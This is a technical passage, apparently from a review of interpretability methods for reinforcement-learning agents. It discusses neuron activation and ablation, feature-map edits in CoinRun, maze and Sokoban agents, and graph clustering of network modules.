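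In another test, a four-legged robot walked through a field of obstacles that it couldn't sense. It covered a distance of 6.6 on its own and 16.9 when people activated its neurons for turning and speed. A robot with vision, trained in the obstacle field, covered 18.6. Cassie, a two-legged robot, was trained only to move forward, but people also made it crouch, jump and do a backflip. For the backflip, Li and colleagues activated neurons matched to height, pitch (forward and backward tilt) and knee force. They note that another neuron may be needed to cancel an unwanted sideways roll.

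These results show that a person can control an agent through a few hidden neurons. They are weaker evidence that frequency matching finds neurons with a special role. People decided when to activate the neurons, and they drove just as successfully without the policy. The researchers also adjusted the strength of each activation according to its effect. The driving comparison didn't include randomly chosen neurons with the same amount of adjustment, so it doesn't show how much the matching contributed.

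### What activation shows that removal does not

Activation and removal both replace a neuron's activity with a chosen value. At a linear readout, holding neuron $i$ at $v$ shifts the output by

$$w_i\,\bigl(v - a_i(x)\bigr)$$

Zero ablation sets $v = 0$, and mean ablation sets $v = \bar a_i$. Activating a neuron usually means setting $v$ near or beyond the end of the neuron's normal range. If $v$ exceeds every value the neuron takes naturally, the shift has the same sign as $w_i$ on every input.

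This makes activation a good test of which way a neuron can push the action. But any neuron with a non-zero steering weight will turn the agent in a consistent direction if $v$ is large enough. If the weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, about half of the neurons will steer left when their activity is raised. A successful turn therefore doesn't show that the policy uses that neuron when it turns by itself.

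Activating a group of neurons can reveal functions that removal misses. If other neurons can do the same job, removing the group may not change the agent's actions, but activating it can still turn the agent. Cassie is a more extreme example because it had learned only to move forward, so removing neurons during its normal walk would never have revealed that some of them could produce a crouch. Activation can also miss functions that removal reveals. For example, if a group only passes on the camera image, holding it at a constant value would produce no particular movement.

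Holding a neuron at a constant value is unnatural if its activity normally rises and falls with each step. Merel and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying natural activity. They took the average sequence of a layer's cell states during a behaviour, then overwrote the same layer with that sequence at another time. During the double-touch task, this sometimes made the rat perform a spin that it normally used when searching the maze. Overwriting layers closer to the motors produced spins more reliably, though the spins also depended on the rat's posture. Overwriting the core rarely caused spins but occasionally caused dashes like those in the maze, which fits the idea that the core influences what the rat tries to do.

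Banino and colleagues also replaced the whole goal code with the code for a random location, and the agent went straight there and circled the spot as if looking for the goal. This is stronger evidence of what the code represents than silencing units, which had only lowered the agent's score, because the researchers could predict the agent's new destination from the code they inserted. Since they replaced all of it, the experiment doesn't show whether the grid-like units or the others determine the destination. Replacing only the grid-like quarter of the units, and then a random quarter, would test this.

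### Pushing activity along principal directions

Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, perturbed whole patterns of activity in a policy that controls a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal, as it walks. The policy passes its observations through two ordinary layers and an LSTM with 128 neurons, then outputs 12 motor torques. The researchers recorded the LSTM's activity while the robot walked at speeds from 0.8 to 2 metres per second, and applied principal component analysis to the recordings.

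During steady walking, the activity repeated a loop with every stride. Rush and colleagues briefly pushed it along one principal direction at a time. Pushes along the dominant directions caused larger responses than pushes along weaker ones, and the activity returned to its usual loop in less than half a stride. A push in the direction the activity was already moving shifted the timing of the stride, but the same push had almost no effect later, when it was at right angles to the movement.

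A circle is the simplest model of this behaviour. Suppose two principal components move around a circle of radius $r$, and $\varphi$ is the current angle. A push of size $\delta$ along the first component has a part $\delta\cos\varphi$ that points outward and a part $-\delta\sin\varphi$ that points along the circle. If the network pulls its activity back to the circle, the outward part disappears and only a change in timing remains:

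$$\Delta\varphi \approx -\frac{\delta}{r}\sin\varphi$$

With $\delta/r = 0.2$, the push can advance or delay the stride by up to about 3% of a cycle. The average change over all moments in the stride is zero, so an experimenter who looked only for a consistent advance or delay would conclude that this component has no effect, even though it can change the timing of every leg.

The dominant directions had the larger effects in this controller, so the size of the activity was a useful guide to its causal importance. It isn't a fully reliable guide, because the immediate effect of a push on the torques depends on the readout weights along that direction, which principal component analysis doesn't use. A direction with little variation could still have a strong effect on one leg.

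Rush and colleagues also report that controllers that recovered poorly from physical shoves kept walking after their recurrent state was set to zero. They interpret this as a sign that these controllers rely more on the sensors and less on the network's memory. In such a controller, much of the rhythm in the recordings could come from the legs through the sensors. Holding the observations constant briefly would help test this, because the rhythm should continue if the LSTM generates it and stop if it follows the legs.

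## Removing and editing feature maps in CoinRun, maze and Sokoban agents

Agents that play from a screen usually begin with convolutional layers. In these layers, unlike in fully connected ones, a neuron's position corresponds to a place in the image, so an experimenter can often see what a channel responds to by overlaying its activity on the image. Researchers have chosen channels this way in three game-playing agents, then removed or edited them to check their interpretations.

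### What position means in a convolutional layer

A convolutional layer stores its activity as a stack of grids, one for each channel. Channel $c$ computes its value at row $i$ and column $j$ from a small window of the layer below:

$$a_c(i,j) = \varphi\Bigl(b_c + \sum_{c'} \sum_{u,v} K_{c,c'}(u,v)\; z_{c'}(i+u,\, j+v)\Bigr)$$

Here $z_{c'}$ is a channel of the layer below, $b_c$ is a bias, $\varphi$ is a function such as the ReLU, and $K$ is the kernel, a small grid of weights (3 by 3, for example). The kernel doesn't depend on $i$ or $j$, so all the neurons in a channel apply the same weights to different parts of the picture. If a coin moves right on the screen, the patch of activity it causes in a coin-detecting channel moves right too, apart from small effects at the edges and from pooling.

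The order of channels is as arbitrary as the order of neurons in a fully connected layer, because shuffling whole channels along with their kernels would leave the network's output unchanged. The positions within each channel form a map, and shuffling them would ruin the output because the next kernel combines each value with its neighbours.

Removing a channel eliminates one detector across the whole image, while removing one patch from every channel eliminates all the detectors at that location. Removing a block of twenty adjacent neurons from a fully connected layer does neither.

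A channel's effect on the action can also depend on where in the image it is active. Suppose a channel detects the goal and contributes +0.3 to the steering when the goal is on the left and −0.3 when it is on the right. Zero ablation shifts the action by −0.3 in the first case and +0.3 in the second, so the average shift over a balanced set of images is zero. This channel would seem to have no function if it were judged by whether removing it shifts the action in one direction, as in the wire-loop experiment, even though it steers the agent to the goal. Sorting the images by the goal's position would reveal what the channel does.

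### Blinding a CoinRun agent to one hazard

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player runs right, avoids moving enemies and stationary buzzsaws, and collects a coin at the end. In 2020, a team of researchers examined an agent they had trained for about 2 billion steps. The agent had five convolutional layers and no memory, and it produced both an action and an estimate of future reward from a single 64-by-64 image. The team found the third convolutional layer much easier to interpret than any other, so they worked with its 32 channels.

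They reduced the 32 channels to a few features with **non-negative matrix factorisation** (NMF). They ran a few thousand images through the network and arranged the results in a matrix $A$, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel. NMF approximates this matrix as a product of two smaller ones:

$$A \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0, \quad H \ge 0$$

Each row of $H$ is a feature, a set of weights on the channels, and $W$ gives the strength of each feature at each position. No entry can be negative, so features can only add to each other, whereas principal component analysis often describes the activity as large patterns that partly cancel.

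The team got more useful features by applying NMF to attributions instead of activities. An attribution measures how much a neuron's activity contributes to an output, here the estimate of future reward $V$. The method they used, integrated gradients, raises all the activities in the layer together from zero to their actual values and adds up the output's sensitivity along the way:

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial V}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\; d\alpha$$

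For a linear output, the attribution is $w_i a_i$, the negative of the zero-ablation shift. Attributions therefore include the readout weights, unlike a ranking by activity. They can be negative, so the team split them into positive and negative parts before applying NMF. With four features, they labelled one as a detector for buzzsaws, one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for the agent itself or enemies moving right.

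To remove a feature with channel weights $v$, the team edited the next layer's kernels so that they ignored the part of the activity along $v$:

$$a \;\to\; a - \frac{v \cdot a}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

Nearly all the weight of each feature was on a single channel, so this was almost the same as zeroing that channel. They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
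|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 1,276 | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 36 | 469 | 97 | 7 |
| Unedited, with invisible buzzsaws | 3,220 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

These are closed-loop tests, but they reveal more than return would because the cause of a failure shows what the agent failed to detect. Each edit also serves as a control for the other, since both removed one feature from the same layer but caused different kinds of failure. General damage therefore can't explain the results. The rise from 12 to 97 collisions with enemies moving right is too large to be chance. The team notes that enemies can turn round, so the agent may have failed to detect an enemy moving left and hit it after it turned. The feature might also have responded weakly to enemies moving right.

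The team chose the features by their effect on the reward estimate, which the agent doesn't use to select actions. The collisions show that the features also affect the agent's actions.

The last row of the table shows the effect of complete blindness to buzzsaws. Making the buzzsaws invisible added 3,183 buzzsaw failures, whereas removing the feature added 1,239, or 39% as many. Repeating the edit raised this share to about half at most before the agent's other abilities suffered, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. Removing the feature increased buzzsaw failures 34-fold, which could have been mistaken for complete blindness without the comparison with invisible buzzsaws.

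### Eleven maps of the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studied an agent that controls a mouse in a maze. Another group had trained the agent with cheese always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. The two routes usually split at a single "decision square", where the mouse's choice indicates which goal it is pursuing.

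The network has 15 convolutional layers. About halfway through, its activations form 128 channels of 16 by 16 values, or 32,768 values in all. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found 11 of these channels in which a patch of positive activity moved with it. The clearest was channel 55, with values of about 0.6 at the cheese and usually around −0.2 elsewhere.

When the researchers zeroed channel 55, the cheese attracted the mouse slightly less across dozens of mazes, and they noticed no other change. The effect may be small because ten other channels contain similar information. Mini and colleagues tested all 11 channels together using resample ablation, replacing their values with values from other mazes. If the channels only indicate where the cheese is, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere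 should mislead the mouse.

In 200 mazes, misleading values changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for values from a maze with the cheese in the same place. A second test, on 30 mazes, measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square and included 11 random channels from the rest of the layer:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
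|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The changes are small partly because most squares are in corridors, where the next step is obvious. As expected, moving the cheese raised the effect of the cheese channels by 0.38 percentage points and didn't raise the effect of the random ones. However, the cheese channels also had a larger effect than the random ones when the cheese was in the same place, where they should have had none. The cheese channels may contain information about other parts of the maze, and Mini and colleagues suspect that the channels they selected happened to have a strong influence on the actions. Mixing 11 channels from one maze with 117 from another could also have disturbed later layers, as in the two-neuron example of Grant and colleagues.

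### Sending the mouse somewhere else

If channel 55 is a map of the cheese, activity at another point on the map should attract the mouse to that point. Mini and colleagues set one of the channel's 256 values to +5.5, about nine times its normal level at the cheese, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the probability that the mouse would walk straight to the chosen square, adjusted for the length of the path:

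$$P = \Bigl(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Bigr)^{1/t}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct action at step $i$. This is an average probability per step. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a value of +1.0 in each. The gap looks small, but over ten steps at these rates the probability of a direct walk would be 1.3% in the first case and 2.6% in the second.

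The edits made the mouse more likely to reach the chosen square at every distance from the route to the top right, but it was still hard to steer to squares far from that route. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other mechanisms for finding cheese that they had not identified.

They call the network's representation of its goal redundant and distributed because many channels show the same location, editing one of them is often enough to redirect the mouse, and the 11 together still don't account for the full effect of the cheese. However, the channels may serve different purposes. Edits to channel 42 seemed to affect the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, and an attribution analysis suggested that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently.

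Another of their experiments shows why it helps to change activity in both directions. They recorded the whole layer's activity with the mouse at the start of a maze, once with the cheese and once without, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it at every step in 100 mazes reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding it did not make the mouse seek cheese more often, though it should have if the vector represented how strongly the mouse was attracted to cheese.

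A better explanation is that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location, while adding it marks cheese that the network has already detected. The effect of subtraction fits either explanation, but this one also predicts that a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in nearly the same place. In the researchers' examples, the cheese had to be within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

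### Sokoban channels that store a plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and a good player has to plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in search. Its network, DRC(3,3), has three convolutional LSTM layers and runs them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel keeps a grid of values from one step to the next.

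Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by eye and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What the channels show |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Movement in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next move, marked at the agent's own square |
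| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, marked across the whole grid |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly the targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

The first three groups are called path channels. Each box-movement channel represents a direction, and the position of its activity represents a square. Strong activity at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. Some channels use strong negative values for this instead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network represents the later move in separate long-term channels. Once the first box has passed, the later move also appears in the short-term channels.

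### Removing memory without removing the channel

Ordinary ablation is a coarse test for a network like this one. When Taufeeque and colleagues held the whole hidden state at its mean at the start of every step, the agent solved no levels. To find out which channels store the plan, they devised a milder method called single-step cache ablation. They set a channel's previous value to zero, then recomputed its activity from the previous observation and the other channels. The channel can still respond to the current situation, but it loses anything it had stored earlier.

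A single memory cell illustrates the difference. Suppose the cell adds the current input to 90% of its previous value:

$$m_t = x_t + 0.9\, m_{t-1}$$

If the input stays at 1, the cell settles at 10. Zero ablation holds it at 0. Cache ablation sets $m_{t-1}$ to 0 and recomputes the cell, which gives 1. This value is more natural than 0, since the cell has it at the start of every episode.

Taufeeque and colleagues then measured how far the share of levels solved fell. The intact agent solves 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels. The last column assumes that the reported drops are relative to that figure:

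| Channels that lost their memory | Number | Drop in solve rate | Levels still solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% | 32% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% | 45% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% | 69% |

The sets in the first and third rows differ in size, so the fair comparison is between the second and third. Removing 37 random path channels did about four times as much damage as removing the 37 non-path channels. On Li and Subramani's measure of necessity, with the non-path channels as the control, the random path channels score about 0.31. Layer doesn't explain the result either, because the non-path channels are spread almost evenly over the three layers (13, 12 and 12), which means the path channels are too.

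The paper describes only one random set of 37, and another might give a somewhat different figure, but the 31-point gap is so wide that this probably doesn't matter. A bigger limitation is that the test measures only the value of stored information. The agent chooses its moves through the eight next-action channels, yet these are among the 37 that did little harm when cleared. The agent can recompute them at each step, so clearing their memory has little effect. The 10.5% is therefore a very poor measure of their importance, as the next experiment confirms.

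### Forcing a different move

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels according to their labels, to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. They tried this at 10,000 points in the agent's games:

| Edited | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
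| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Along a linear probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Along a linear probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

Removing a channel shows whether the agent needs it, while editing the channel also tests whether its label is correct. If a channel labelled "right" actually represented "left", removing it might do just as much harm, but raising its activity would send the agent the wrong way. To make the agent push a box right at a certain square, the researchers also have to edit the "right" channel at the corresponding position, so incorrect labels would be unlikely to produce a rate of 86%.

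The box-movement channels' 86.3% is better evidence that the agent acts on a stored plan than the pooled next-action channels' 99.7%. The pooled channels feed directly into the final layers that select the move, so changing them is close to changing the output itself, while the box-movement channels are further from the output. Taufeeque and colleagues say the agent-movement channels scored only 53.2% because they influence the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves of both kinds. Testing only moves without a push would check this explanation.

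### Channels compared with linear probes

Earlier studies of the same type of agent had looked for plans with linear probes instead of individual channels. A linear probe predicts something, such as the direction in which a box will leave a square, from a weighted sum of many channels:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ contains the channels' activities, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from fitting the probe to recorded games, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. To edit the plan, researchers shift the activities along $w$ until the probe predicts a different move.

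*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to show that the agent forms plans, and interventions to show that these plans affect its actions. The plans emerged during training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation time. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the probe for future box movements had the strongest causal effect of the probes tested.

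A probe needs no hand labels and can find information spread over many channels. But because it is fitted to predict, it gives weight to any channel that helps the prediction, whether or not the agent uses it. Suppose two channels always have the same activity and only one affects the move. The probe may weight them equally, and then an edit of a given size along the probe's direction changes the channel that matters by only 71% of that size. Taufeeque and colleagues explain the probes' lower success this way.

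The channels clearly outperformed the probe for agent movement, scoring 53.2% against 20.7%. For box movement, the channels scored 86.3% (±2.1 points) and the probe 82.5% (±2.5 points), so the advantage may be small or absent. Both methods found nearly the same plan, and the main benefit of the channels is that researchers can trace how the kernels connecting them build that plan.

### Editing a plan while it forms

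*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* had reported that plans seem to grow from the box and the target at the same time, as in a bidirectional search. Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that would do this by extending a path one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Where the path meets an obstacle, negative values appear, and the same kernels pass these values back along the path, erasing it.

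To test the role of the negative values, the researchers flipped their sign. In one level, the plan then ran through a wall. Across 512 levels, the edit kept the neighbouring square in the plan 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels. The experiment also reveals a weakness of zero ablation, which removes both the planned path and the signal about the wall.

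*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* had found no mechanism for choosing between plans. Taufeeque and colleagues identified one in the kernels that connect short-term channels for different directions. These connections are mostly negative, so the strongest direction at a square suppresses the others. In a level with two equally good routes, the agent normally settled on one within two steps. When the researchers zeroed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

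They also predicted that the agent would prefer whichever path was completed first, even if it was longer. They wrote two paths into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, with two squares of each left unfinished. The agent took the longer path. When they left three squares unfinished on the long path and two on the short one, it took the short path. This is a demanding test, because a general preference for short paths would have led to the same choice both times. The result comes from a single specially built level, though.

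The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 grids. In a family of zigzag levels, it failed on any grid larger than 15 by 15, apparently because activity faded along long paths. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25 by 25. Strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well, so those channels alone don't explain the improvement.

### Where hand labels could mislead

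The comparison between path channels and other channels depends on labels that people assigned by eye, and some of the notes behind these labels are tentative. One channel in the combined-path group is described as "unclear", with a guess that one of its squares tracks time or expected reward. According to the notes, ablating one channel in the entity group changed the agent's behaviour in 18 of 20 levels, so at least one channel outside the path group has a large effect on behaviour.

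Taufeeque and colleagues checked the labels by predicting each channel's activity from the visible objects and the future movements of the agent and boxes. For box-movement channels, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 66%, compared with 21% using the visible objects alone. Adding future movements raised the correlation from 23% to 48% for combined-path channels. It raised the correlation almost as much for the unlabelled channels, from 16% to 40%, so some of them probably contain parts of the plan too.

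Random mistakes of this kind would make the two groups more alike and so reduce the gap between 41.3% and 10.5%. But mistakes could exaggerate the gap if the researchers knew what removing a channel did before they labelled it. The remark about 18 of 20 levels shows that they had ablated at least some channels individually, and they describe the unlabelled ones as "not very useful". It would be safer to settle the labels before ablating any channels, or to have someone label them without seeing the ablation results.

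Researchers can also disagree about how many features are interpretable. In the CoinRun study, two researchers independently judged the features of agents trained on different numbers of levels. For one agent trained on 100 levels, the first researcher counted 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the second 8.75%. For an agent trained on 100,000 levels, the figures were 91.25% and 70%. A feature with a clear label can also respond to something else. The game displays the agent's speed in the top left corner of the screen, and the feature that detected coins elsewhere in the image also responded to that display.

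An automatic rule avoids some of these problems. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more Sokoban agents from different random starts and labelled a channel as a movement channel if it predicted future moves with an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.95. The AUC is the probability that the channel is more active at a square where the move will happen than at one where it won't. On the original agent, this rule agreed only partly with the hand labels, with an F1 score of 73.7% (100% would mean no missed channels and no false ones). It found 28 to 36 movement channels in each new agent. All four agents had kernels that extend paths, and most had mutual suppression between directions. Taufeeque and colleagues report no removals or edits on these agents, so the evidence that the channels control behaviour still comes from one trained network.

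## Groups found from the connections between neurons

Taufeeque and colleagues sorted channels by eye and then examined the kernels that connect them. In graph clustering, an algorithm instead divides the neurons into groups using the trained weights, and researchers then interpret the groups.

### Turning a network into a graph

A neural network can be represented as a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between them. Each neuron is a node, and each weight is an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value. In a convolutional layer, each channel is a node, and the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the kernel that connects them. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) also builds graphs from activity, where the edge between two neurons is the squared rank correlation between their activities.

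Taking absolute values discards the sign of each connection. A neuron with a readout weight of +0.5 for steering and another with −0.5 have equally strong edges to the steering output. If they also share their inputs, a clustering algorithm will probably put them in the same group. The method is therefore better suited to finding neurons that affect steering in either direction than to finding only those that push it left.

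### Modularity and the Louvain algorithm

The modularity score $Q$ measures how much more connection weight lies inside the groups than random wiring would put there:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i,j} \left( A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m} \right) \delta(c_i, c_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of neuron $i$'s edges, and $m$ is the total strength of all edges in the graph. The last factor is 1 if the two neurons are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term $k_i k_j / 2m$ is the strength we would expect between the two neurons if the wiring were random but each neuron kept the same total edge strength.

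Suppose the edges have a total strength of 10, with 4 inside each of two groups and 2 between them. Random wiring would put 2.5 inside each group. Each group therefore adds (4 − 2.5)/10 = 0.15 to $Q$, for a total of 0.3. Putting all the neurons into one group gives a $Q$ of 0.

There are too many possible divisions to calculate $Q$ for each. The Louvain algorithm starts with every neuron in its own group and moves neurons one at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises $Q$ the most. When no move raises $Q$, it treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. It finds a good division, though not always the best one, and the number of groups does not have to be set in advance.

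### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering aims for a low normalized cut, or n-cut, which measures how much connection weight crosses between groups:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that leave group $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its neurons' totals $k_i$. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of connection weight that crosses a boundary. In the example above, the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4 for two groups, so the share is 20%.

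Finding the lowest possible n-cut is also impractical, so the algorithm solves an easier problem. It gives each neuron $i$ a number $f_i$ and looks for numbers that make

$$\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

small, so that strongly connected neurons get similar values. Giving every neuron the same number is a trivial solution, so each further solution has to differ from the earlier ones. (Formally, the solutions are eigenvectors of a matrix called the normalized graph Laplacian.) The first $k$ solutions give every neuron $k$ coordinates, and k-means sorts the neurons into $k$ clusters. Since k-means always returns clusters, the researchers need a comparison with networks that have no special structure.

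### How clustered ordinary networks are

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) made this comparison for small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Training ended with the pruning of 90% of the weights. With four clusters, untrained networks had n-cuts of 2.3 to 2.45, meaning about 60% of the connection weight crossed between clusters. In pruned networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the share was 47%. Shuffling the weights within each layer raised it to 50%. The difference is small but consistent, since all ten networks were more clustered than every one of 320 shuffled versions. Only one of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 passed the same test.

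Dropout made networks more clustered. It lowered the share to 43% for Fashion-MNIST and raised the number of passing CIFAR-10 networks from one to nine. The difference existed before pruning. Lillian and colleagues also trained their wire-loop policy with dropout, so it may have contained modules, which their blocks of adjacent neurons would have cut across at random.

Learning also mattered, since networks that trained on random images but failed to fit the labels were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, with 12 clusters and 50 shuffled versions of each network. Filan (2024) summarizes this work in a dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, reporting that trained networks are typically more clustered than untrained ones, and often more clustered than their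 shuffled versions.

### Removing clusters from image classifiers

The researchers then tested whether the clusters mattered to the network's performance. Removing a whole cluster would damage several layers at once, so they removed only a cluster's neurons in a single layer and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random sets of the same size from that layer. All the networks were image classifiers, so the tests don't involve actions.

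*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* gives full results for one Fashion-MNIST network with 24 such parts. The table shows five of them.

| Layer | Share of the layer removed | Accuracy lost (points) | Average loss for random sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 18.7 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 32% | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 46% | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 22% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

For 14 of the 24 parts (58%), removal did more damage than removing any of the 100 random sets. Nine of those 14 (38% of all parts) also met the study's two other criteria for importance, a loss of more than one percentage point and a size of at least 5% of the layer. Six of the 15 parts that failed at least one criterion were too small.

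In the first row, a quarter of the layer could be almost irrelevant or essential, depending on which neurons it contained. Training with dropout may explain part of this difference. If several neurons carry nearly the same information, removing a random set usually leaves some of them in place, while removing a cluster may take out all of them. Hod and colleagues doubted that this was the only explanation, because neurons with similar activity should be easier to find from correlations than from weights, yet clusters based on correlations weren't reliably more important.

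Hod and colleagues repeated the test on five kinds of image classifier, including two large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. They clustered each kind in four ways and compared every cluster part with 19 random sets. They don't report how many parts passed. Instead, they ranked each part's damage against its random sets, expressed the rank as a fraction $p_i$ (low for unusually harmful removals) and calculated

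$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

The scores ranged from 1.10 to 2.54 across the 20 combinations of network and clustering method, all above the chance average of 0.98. But removing a part did clearly more damage on average than removing a random set in only five combinations, and it did less damage in 13.

The two results are compatible because $F$ gives most weight to the lowest ranks. If removing one part does more damage than removing any of its random sets ($p = 0.025$), and removing another does less damage than removing any of its own ($p = 0.975$), $F$ is 1.86 even though their average rank is exactly what chance would give. Clustering finds some groups that matter a lot and others that matter less than a random sample of the layer.

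Differences in connection strength alone might cause this. The random sets matched each group's layer and size but not the total strength of its connections. If clustering puts strongly connected neurons in some groups and weakly connected ones in others, removing the strongly connected groups will do more damage than removing random sets, and removing the weakly connected groups will do less, whether or not any group has its own function. Random sets that also matched total connection strength would be a better control.

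Hod and colleagues also measured whether removing a part hurt some classes more than others, which is the closest equivalent to shifting an action in one direction. In all 20 combinations, removing a part damaged the classes more evenly, on average, than removing a random set did. The clusters in these classifiers were therefore not specific to single classes such as trousers or cats, and may instead have detected features that many classes share. Hod and colleagues also generated images that excited a whole part as strongly as possible. In most combinations, the neurons in a part responded together more strongly than random neurons did.

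### A policy that pays for long connections

Ordinary training doesn't encourage neighbouring neurons to work together, because swapping the positions of two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) encouraged neighbouring neurons to work together by training policies with a penalty on long connections.

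They trained agents on three grid games. In Go-to-Key, the agent has to reach the correct one of two keys on a 4-by-4 grid. In Dynamic Obstacles, it has to reach a goal on a 4-by-4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third game is a 3D version of Dynamic Obstacles on a 3-by-3-by-2 grid. The agent receives the positions of the objects relative to itself as separate coordinates, rather than an image, and moves one square at a time along one axis. Reaching the target earns a reward of 1, so the average return is also the success rate. An episode ends after success, a collision, a visit to the wrong key or 100 steps.

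Each policy had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Soligo and colleagues gave every neuron a position on a plane, with the layers one unit apart and the neurons of a layer spread over a width of one unit. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

$$L_\text{cc} = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\bigl((d_{ij} - d_s)\,\lvert w_{ij}\rvert + 1\bigr)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The constant $d_s$, which they set to 0.95, determines how much distance matters. For a weight of 1 between neurons directly opposite each other, the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is $\log 1.05$, or about 0.05. For the same weight across the full width of the layer it is 0.38, nearly eight times as much.

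The logarithm also favours a few large weights over many small ones. Two full-width weights of 1 together add 0.76 to the penalty, while a single full-width weight of 2 adds 0.66. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights would be the same in both cases.

A useful connection might have a large penalty only because its two neurons happened to start far apart. To fix this, the researchers regularly took the ten neurons in each layer with the strongest connections and tried swapping each with every other neuron in the layer. They kept the swap that lowered the penalty the most. Each neuron's weights moved with it, so swaps didn't change the policy's computation or its actions.

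A neuron's position in these layers has meaning because training rewards it. By the end of training, the input for an object's horizontal position was near the outputs for moving left and right, and the neurons connecting them were in between. Removing a block of adjacent neurons, as Lillian and colleagues did, would be a sensible experiment in such a policy.

The researchers introduced the penalty gradually, after the agent had trained for a fifth of the allotted steps. They later deleted the weakest weights and neurons and continued training without the penalty. Policies trained without the distance term, or without the swapping, had less clearly separated modules.

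### Merging the Louvain groups

The standard Louvain algorithm divided these policies badly. The baseline for $Q$ is random wiring, which allows an edge between any two neurons, but a layered network has edges only between consecutive layers. A module that runs from input to output therefore has relatively few internal connections, and the algorithm tends to cut it into pieces. Inputs are also a problem because each may connect to many neurons and so look like the centre of a group.

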